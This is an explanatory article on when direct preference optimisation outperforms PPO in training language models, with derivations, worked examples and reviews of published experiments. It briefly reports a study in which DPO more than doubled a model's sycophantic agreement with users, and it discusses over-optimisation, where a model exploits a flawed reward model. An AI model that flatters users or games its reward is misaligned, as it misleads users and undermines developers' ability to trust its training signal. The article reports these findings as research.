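# When DPO outperforms PPO and when it does not

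## How DPO and PPO train a model on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two ways of training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use them late in a chatbot's training, once the model can write fluently and follow a question-and-answer format. This training steers it towards answers that people find helpful, safe or well written, qualities that are easier to recognise by comparing answers than to define in rules.

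PPO, the older method, comes from general reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. It was used to train the agents that mastered the video game Dota 2, and it became the usual algorithm in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train the first version of ChatGPT. DPO dates from May 2023, when *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a loss function from ordinary classification could replace the reinforcement learning.

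A common rule of thumb is to use DPO for simple tasks, small models and tight budgets, and PPO for safety-critical training and fine-grained rewards. Whether it holds depends on how each method uses the same preference comparisons.

### Preference pairs and a model of choice

Before either method starts, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to imitate example answers. In the standard recipe, the SFT model then writes two answers to each prompt, and a labeller marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt and its two labelled answers form a preference pair. For example, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers and a label showing which one a person preferred. The labeller can also be a language model, and most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now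 hold pairs judged by a strong one, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

A label records only which answer won. To get from labels to something a training program can maximise, both methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

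$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88, so the formula allows for a labeller who sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer. DPO relies on the fact that adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, which depends only on the difference between them.

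### The objective that both methods share

If the scores were exact, training could simply push the model towards the highest-scoring answers. In practice they are estimates from a limited set of pairs, and a model trained hard enough against an estimate ends up with answers that score well and read badly. The term for this is over-optimisation: a proxy score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Both methods therefore hold the model close to its starting point. They keep a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model, as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and look for the model $\pi$ that solves

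$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own answers, and the other is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model moves towards answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference and leaves it less freedom to raise the reward. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in a single experiment. They include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because the model could otherwise collapse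 into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) writes this objective as a single average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The penalty is then subtracted from each answer's reward, which is how PPO applies it.

### The PPO loop

PPO needs a score for any answer the model might produce, including answers that no labeller has read. Developers therefore begin with a reward model. They take a language model, often the SFT model itself, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the preference pairs with the loss

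$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe many developers copied, used 33,000 prompts for this stage and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

Training then runs as a loop. The current model writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores every finished answer. An answer that reaches the length limit without ending usually gets a fixed penalty instead, because reward models score truncated text erratically. The reference model, a copy of the model from before training, then computes the log-probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) in the same text. For each token, the program subtracts from the reward $\beta$ times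 the difference between the current model's log-probability and the reference model's. This is the KL penalty, and it is applied before the model is updated.

A raw reward is a poor training signal because the same score may be excellent for a hard prompt and mediocre for an easy one. PPO therefore compares the reward with the prediction of a value model, or critic, which is another copy of the language model. At each token, the value model predicts how much reward is still to come, and the token's advantage is the outcome minus that prediction. In Lambert's example, an answer earns 0.73 and the value model's predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, so the first token's advantage is 0.28 and the last token's is zero.

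Most implementations refine this with generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the change in prediction at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

and adds up the later changes with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token, commonly 0.95. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives back the plain difference between outcome and prediction. A lower value leans more on the value model and less on the luck of one sample.

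The update itself raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. To keep each step small, PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote the batch, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it, and its advantage is positive. Updates can push it up to 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, its gradient is zero, and the token gets no further push from this batch. With a negative advantage the same thing happens below 0.08. The clip does not block a correction, though: if a good token has slipped to 0.07, the full gradient still applies.

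The clip limits how far the model moves from the version that wrote the current batch, which changes with every batch, while the KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model. Many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1, so the clip has no effect and only the KL penalty restrains the model. Training for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used four passes over each batch for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters and, for stability, one pass for the 405 billion version.

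After the update, the new model writes new answers and the loop repeats. In the web edition of the book chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert counts four models in the loop: the one being trained, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. Much of the compute PPO needs goes to running all four.

### How DPO removes the reward model

The derivation of DPO starts from the same objective and the fact that, for any reward, the best possible model has an exact formula:

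$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big).$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to 1. The proof starts by dividing the objective by $\beta$ and flipping its sign, which leaves the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$ to minimise. Adding and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ turns that average into $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, minimising the average means minimising the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

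Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The reweighted values are $0.5e \approx 1.359$, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to $Z \approx 1.859$, so the best model's probabilities are about 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first answer would have more than 99.9% of the probability. An answer with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward.

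For real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every answer the model could possibly give. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the formula for the reward. Let $\Delta^*(y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of an answer $y$, which is positive if the best model makes that answer more probable than the reference model does. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

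The reward of an answer is thus $\beta$ times a log-ratio of two probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so that term is the same for both, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between scores. The constant cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[\Delta^*(y_w) - \Delta^*(y_l)\big].$$

In the three-answer example, the log-ratios of the first two answers are 0.38 and −0.62, and $\log Z$ is 0.62. Adding $\log Z$ to each gives rewards of 1 and 0. The gap between the two answers is 1 with or without this constant.

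What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and to choose the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of an answer, the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

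The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the previous section, with a log-ratio in place of the reward model's output. The language model serves as its own reward model, and training requires only the probabilities that two models, one being trained and one frozen, assign to existing text.

DPO's loss and PPO's objective are equivalent in their ideal solution. With a finite set of preference pairs, however, DPO's loss contains only the probabilities of the answers in those pairs, so it doesn't measure what happens to the other answers the model could give.

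### One pair, with numbers

When DPO training begins, the model and its reference are the same, so the log-ratios for the preferred and rejected responses are both 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$.

Suppose training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 3. The gap between the log-ratios is $2 - (-3) = 5$, and multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.5. Then $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.622 \approx 0.474$.

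The chosen answer has become about 7 times as probable and the rejected one about 20 times less probable, yet the loss has dropped by less than a third. With $\beta = 1$, the same shifts would have reduced the loss to 0.007, and the pair would have had almost no further effect on training. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps a DPO model closer to the reference model, because a smaller departure is enough to bring the loss near zero.

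The pair also influences training less as the model learns to rank it correctly. Its gradient is multiplied by a weight, $\sigma$ applied to the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 after the shifts above. The weight would be above 0.5 if the model ranked the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight important because the model's output degenerated when they trained it with a version of the method that lacked the weight.

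If the chosen answer's log-probability instead falls by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, the gap is again 5 and the loss is again 0.474, although the model has become less likely to give the chosen answer. Lambert reports that both probabilities commonly fall during DPO training. The lost probability must move to other answers, which may be ones that appear in no pair. How much harm this does is not well established.

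### Three differences between the methods

DPO and PPO differ in their loss, in where the answers they train on come from, and in whether they use a separate reward model. Experiments often change all three at once, although each can be changed independently.

DPO minimizes a classification loss on pairs of answers, and its gradient can be computed exactly from the data. PPO estimates its gradient from sampled answers and their advantages. A preference label records only which answer is better, not by how much, so plain DPO treats slight and strong preferences alike, whereas a reward model gives each answer a numerical score.

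Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training uses answers generated during training. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model. Standard DPO is offline, and PPO is online and close to on-policy. When PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch, the model moves slightly away from the version that generated the batch, and the ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for that. The answers in an offline dataset may come from a quite different model. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, developers took the chosen answers from a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. A mismatch between the answers in the data and those the model produces is called a distribution shift. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, first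 fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model.

Iterative DPO keeps the DPO loss but changes where the training pairs come from. In each round, developers sample new answers from the current model, have them labelled, and train on the new pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats offline and online DPO as separate learning frameworks.

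Xu and colleagues point out that some recent versions of iterative DPO also use a learned reward model, and that PPO can do without one where a true reward is available. This verifiable reward comes from a check, such as running a program's unit tests or comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value model. It samples several answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers passes a test and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the passing answer's advantage is +0.75 before the division and the others' is −0.25.

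| Method | Loss | Source of the answers | Where the preference signal comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Classification on pairs | Fixed dataset | Labels in the dataset |
| Iterative DPO | Classification on pairs | New answers in each round | New labels from people, a judge model or a reward model |
| PPO | Clipped update with a value model | New answers in each batch | Reward model or verifiable reward |
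| GRPO | Clipped update with a group average | Several new answers per prompt in each batch | Reward model or verifiable reward |

An experiment that compares offline DPO with PPO using a reward model changes every column at once, so we can't tell from a gap alone which column caused it. Recent practice complicates the comparison further because some training no longer uses the objective that DPO and PPO share. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have turned off the KL penalty in that objective.

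### What "outperforms" can mean

Most evaluations of chat models use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge may be a person or a language model, and changing the judge or its instructions can change which model wins. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, DPO won 47% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, 54% when GPT-4 was also asked which summary was more concise, and 58% with human judges.

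A reward score is the average rating that a reward model or known scoring rule gives to a model's answers. A model can nearly always gain reward by moving further from the reference model, so the score means little without the KL divergence between the two. A fair test compares the methods at equal divergence. If the scoring uses the reward model that PPO trained against, a high score may reflect over-optimisation rather than better answers.

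For code and mathematics, experimenters can measure a test pass rate, the share of problems for which an answer passes a check. This rate doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it does depend on how many attempts the model gets. For programming contest problems, Xu and colleagues report 10@1k, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten programs selected from a thousand samples is correct. A model can do well on that measure and still be unreliable on a single try.

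A safety rate is the share of a model's answers that an evaluation model classifies as safe. It can conflict directly with a win rate for helpfulness. A model that refused every request would have a perfect safety rate but lose nearly every comparison judged on helpfulness. Xu and colleagues used a dataset that labels the two qualities separately, so they had to merge the labels before training. If both answers in a pair were safe, they took the more helpful one as the chosen answer. Otherwise, they took the safer one.

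## The case for DPO

Supporters of DPO argue that it has the same optimum as PPO and fewer parts that can go wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give two theoretical reasons. The first is that, in principle, DPO can represent the same rewards without a separate reward model. As long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt.

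Second, DPO does not need to estimate that constant, $\beta \log Z(x)$, because it cancels. PPO's gradient can be very noisy without an estimate. A value model can supply one but is difficult to train, and subtracting the score of a single human-written answer is only a rough substitute.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" (2023) tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Its results are still the usual starting point for the claim that DPO matches or beats PPO.

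### Positive film reviews

The most controlled experiment used GPT-2 large (774 million parameters). The model was given the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. A separate sentiment classifier replaced the human labeller. It scored four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and pairing the four in every possible way gave six preference pairs per opening.

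The classifier defined the true reward, so this experiment didn't need a judge or produce win rates. Rafailov and colleagues plotted each model's average classifier score against its KL divergence from the reference model. They compared DPO with PPO using a learned reward model, PPO using the classifier's own scores, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. They also tested unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting. Across 22 runs with different settings, DPO reached the highest score at every level of divergence.

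Surprisingly, DPO beat even the PPO runs that optimised the classifier's own scores, which were the true reward. The exact solution of the objective that DPO and PPO share gives the highest reward possible at its level of divergence, so with perfect optimisation these runs would have matched or beaten DPO. PPO therefore fell short of its own optimum. This supports the claim that DPO is easier to optimise, but it does not show how well a better PPO run would do.

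### Reddit summaries

For summarisation, DPO and PPO both started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The preference pairs came from an earlier study by Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers had compared summaries from a different but similarly trained model. The other baselines were the SFT model, GPT-J without fine-tuning, further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries, and best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model selects one of N generated summaries.

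GPT-4 judged each summary against a human-written one. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the test at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. DPO won about 61% of comparisons at temperature 0, where PPO had its best result, 57%. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling.

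DPO's four-point lead at the best setting is modest, but its advantage was larger at higher temperatures, where PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning while DPO's fell much less. This robustness matters to a developer who wants varied answers.

Rafailov and colleagues then tested the same two models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO's. DPO's lead was larger than on Reddit posts, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit prompts. The test covers only one change of subject within one task, and they call the result initial evidence.

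Finally, human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of their judgements. They made 272 judgements of about 150 pairs of summaries. Most pairs were read by two people, who agreed with each other 65% of the time. A rough calculation puts the margin of error near seven percentage points either way, so the result favours DPO, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

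### Single-turn dialogue

The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's public dialogue dataset. No SFT model existed for this data, so Rafailov and colleagues made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen answers. GPT-4 then judged whether each method's answers were more helpful than the chosen answers in the test set. DPO's answers did better than the chosen ones, and this advantage stayed fairly stable during training at different sampling temperatures.

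The other methods in this comparison were the fine-tuned reference model, Pythia with two worked examples in its prompt, and best-of-128 sampling. DPO performed as well as best-of-128 or better, although it samples only one answer per prompt. Best-of-128 also served as a substitute for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a 6-billion-parameter PPO model that other developers had trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model.

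Only the sentiment and summarisation experiments compare DPO with PPO runs from the same starting model. The dialogue result shows that DPO can improve a small chatbot, but not that DPO improves it more than a working PPO run would.

### How much tuning, and which judge

Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO achieved these results "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". For summarisation they changed $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept their other defaults, and they suggest that more tuning might have helped. On sentiment they put more work into PPO than DPO. They ran one version of PPO with a software library's standard settings and their own version with normalised rewards, batches of 1,024 samples and further tuning, and they tried four targets for the KL divergence.

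For summarisation, the DPO paper lists DPO's settings but not PPO's, so it is hard to know whether 57% was close to the best PPO could do. This matters because PPO has many more settings that can go wrong, and Xu and colleagues later made its tuning a central part of their reply.

The other weakness is the use of GPT-4 as the judge. With a simple prompt asking which summary was better, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. For their main results, Rafailov and colleagues therefore used a prompt that also asked for conciseness. This raised DPO's win rate against PPO, so in this case the bias towards length had worked against DPO. Even with this prompt, GPT-4 preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's only 32% of the time, while people did so 43% of the time.

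The human study that checked GPT-4's judgments covered only summaries, and the prompt GPT-4 used to judge dialogue didn't mention length. In one published example, a user asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The DPO model wrote until it reached the length limit and wrongly described African Americans as the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time. The dataset's answer asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4 chose the DPO answer, judging it more detailed.

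The judge, GPT-4, could also err against DPO. When a user asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented method for memorising numbers. GPT-4 preferred the dataset's answer, 11, calling it direct and accurate. Such examples don't show how often GPT-4 made mistakes, but they are a reason to trust the dialogue win rates less than the summarisation ones.

### Early adoption and Llama 3

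The 2023 experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, trained its Tülu 2 chat models with DPO at sizes up to 70 billion. According to *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), training was stable at that size, and the largest model scored higher than a version of GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts.

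The models also wrote longer answers after DPO, so some of their gain may come from the judge's preference for longer answers. Their other capabilities changed little, except that scores on a multilingual question-answering test fell significantly. Tülu 2 showed that DPO could train a large open model without the engineering that PPO requires, but it had no PPO model of the same size for comparison.

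The most cited endorsement of DPO is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta explored PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on benchmarks such as IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The paper is good evidence of what a well-resourced team concluded for a model with 405 billion parameters, but outsiders can't check how close the comparison was because Meta didn't publish its PPO scores or explain how it tuned those runs.

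Meta's version of DPO also differed from the 2023 recipe. Meta ran six rounds of training, collected new human preferences in each, and trained mainly on the latest batches, whose answers came from the best models of earlier rounds. Annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, and Meta discarded the pairs with weak preferences. In this form of iterative DPO, the training data were much closer to the current model's own answers than a fixed public dataset would have been.

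Meta also changed the loss in two ways. It excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, because they appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta also added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer probable, which counters the tendency for both answers in a pair to become less likely.

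Meta also trained a reward model on all its preference data. For each prompt, it sampled 10 to 30 answers, used the reward model to pick the best one, and added that answer to the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3 therefore supports replacing PPO's training loop with DPO, but it is weak evidence for replacing the whole PPO pipeline with a single pass over a fixed dataset.

### A published comparison from Tülu 3

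Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) compared several ways of training an early SFT model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model's average benchmark score was 55.7 before this training. Plain DPO reached 55.2, and PPO reached 54.5 and 55.5 with two different KL penalties, so neither method improved the model.

Only length-normalised DPO did. This version divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, $|y|$:

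$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\Delta_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right).$$

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can build up a large one through many small changes. Dividing by length removes that advantage. It also explains why the developers' final $\beta$ was 5 instead of the usual 0.1. The effective value is $\beta$ divided by length, which is 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

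The best length-normalised DPO run scored 57.3 and the worst 46.8. With the learning rate and $\beta$ unchanged, cutting training from three passes over the data to one raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. These results cast doubt on the claim that DPO needs virtually no tuning. The comparison also covered six settings for length-normalised DPO and only two for PPO, so it can't show that the better method won.

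Later in development, Ai2 compared the two methods more closely. It trained a reward model on the same kind of preference mix that it was using for DPO and ran PPO on the same prompts, with four strengths of KL penalty and two learning-rate schedules. PPO's average scores were similar to DPO's, though slightly lower, and the runs took considerably more compute. The developers had trained the reward model only once and had not tuned it, and they wrote that more tuning or a larger budget might well improve PPO. They chose DPO for preference training because it was more economical. Their case for DPO is that it reaches roughly equal quality with less compute, which is a narrower claim than Meta's.

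### DPO before reinforcement learning

Ai2 kept PPO in the final Tülu 3 recipe, which runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO on preference pairs, then PPO with verifiable rewards for mathematics and instruction following. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score across twelve benchmarks was 60.1 after SFT, 64.4 after DPO and 64.8 after PPO. The PPO stage changed the average little because it targeted a few skills, but it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3 to 87.6. Because the two methods serve different purposes in this recipe, these scores don't show which would do better at the same task.

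Ai2 kept the order for its next generation of models but replaced PPO with a variant of GRPO. The scores in *Olmo 3* (2025) for the 32-billion-parameter model without extended reasoning show the contribution of each stage:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
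| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO produced large gains in both mathematics and chat. Reinforcement learning then improved results much further on the hardest mathematics but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, by about ten points. This pattern fits using DPO for preferences and reinforcement learning for tasks with a verifiable reward, although the reinforcement learning also included chat prompts scored by a judge model.

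Ai2 also tested whether DPO improved the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The SFT model averaged 70.1. DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone on eight of the ten benchmarks. These are single runs in which the reinforcement learning stopped after 1,000 steps, and the stages used different data and rewards, so the small lead of DPO over reinforcement learning alone is weak evidence that DPO is better. The gain from using both is better supported.

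A related experiment suggests that a DPO stage can help even when imitation has stopped working because DPO learns from the contrast between the answers in each pair. When Ai2 fine-tuned a development version of the model on only the chosen answers from its strong-and-weak Qwen 3 pairs, the average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Running DPO on the full pairs instead raised the score to 72.9.

That contrast can also teach unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs from the strong and weak Qwen models produced a higher rate than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. The data therefore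 mattered as well as the loss, but there is no matching PPO run to show whether a reward model trained on the same pairs would have avoided the problem.

Developers were still choosing DPO in 2026. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model trained with two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning, without a separate SFT stage. The first round used a broad mixture of preferences, and the second used long research tasks of up to 64,000 tokens. The developers chose DPO because they believed it gives reinforcement learning a better starting point at substantially lower cost.

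*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes applying SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The team had to adapt DPO to this design, so during that stage they switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks, because these could change which sub-networks handled which tokens.

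These releases show that DPO remains a practical way to use preference data, including in models that later undergo reinforcement learning. They provide limited evidence about how DPO compares with PPO, because developers who adopt DPO rarely publish a well-tuned PPO run on the same data. They are also a selective sample. Liu and colleagues note that the companies behind leading proprietary models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, don't disclose their training methods. The known uses of DPO therefore come mostly from developers who release their models openly, some of whom, such as Ai2, cite limited resources as a reason for choosing it.

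## The case for PPO

Defenders of PPO argue that it lost the early comparisons because experimenters ran it badly. Xu and colleagues made this case in 2024, noting that DPO models led many academic benchmarks while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had relied on PPO. They gave a theoretical analysis of the solutions that DPO's loss allows and ran experiments to measure how much PPO gains from better settings.

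### Theorem 4.1 and its counterexample

Theorem 4.1 in their paper compares two sets of models. The PPO set contains every model that PPO could produce if the reward model fitted the preference pairs as well as possible and the language model then maximised the shared objective for that reward. The DPO set contains every model that minimises the DPO loss on the same pairs. According to the theorem, the DPO set includes the entire PPO set, along with models that PPO could never produce.

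The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, which shows that if a language model is optimal for a best-fitting reward model, its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No other language model can have a lower DPO loss, because its log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$ would then form a reward model with a lower loss than the best one. DPO therefore doesn't avoid the faults of reward models by leaving the reward model out, since any solution that exploits a mistaken reward also minimises the DPO loss.

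For the second half, Xu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains one pair, in which $y_1$ was preferred to $y_2$, and no comparisons involving $y_3$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained model gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

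$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\Big(1 + \big(\tfrac{b}{a}\big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

This is zero whenever $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. The probability of $y_3$ doesn't appear, so a model with $b = 0$ can give 0.9 of its probability to $y_3$, an answer absent from the data, and still have zero loss. PPO can't reach that model, because its optimum keeps $y_3$ at the reference model's probability of zero.

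### How much the theorem proves

Because the example has a single pair and a single label, the reward-model loss $-\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ keeps shrinking as the difference between the scores grows. No finite reward model minimizes it, so the PPO solution of 1, 0, 0 is a limit that training approaches. Mixed labels give a finite optimum. If nine out of ten labellers prefer $y_1$, the best difference is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

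The zero in the reference model matters more, because a language model gives every string of text a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, with $\beta = 1$ and the nine-to-one labels. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever $y_1$ is nine times as probable as $y_2$, so the probabilities 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90 qualify. PPO can now reach these probabilities too, because no label constrains the reward of $y_3$. A reward model with scores of −1.61, −3.81 and 2.20 fits the data as well as any other, and the optimal model for those scores is again 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. Whenever the reference model gives every answer some probability and the reward model can take any form, the sets of models that DPO and PPO can reach are identical. DPO's set is larger in the theorem because the reference model there gives one answer zero probability.

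The theorem also lists the models with the lowest loss without showing which of them training reaches. Training starts from the reference model, which narrows the possibilities considerably. In a model that applies a softmax to one adjustable score per answer, each DPO step raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. If the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, training ends near 0.84, 0.09 and 0.06, so the unseen answer becomes less likely. If the reference model instead favours the rejected answer, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, training ends at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, so the unseen answer becomes more likely but stays far from 0.9.

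Xu and colleagues observed roughly this milder drift when they trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers, using only a few preference pairs per prompt. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some answers outside the pairs, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it samples such answers during training and the KL penalty applies to each sample. The practical worry about these answers therefore remains despite the theorem's weaknesses, although the reward model's scores for them may also be wrong.

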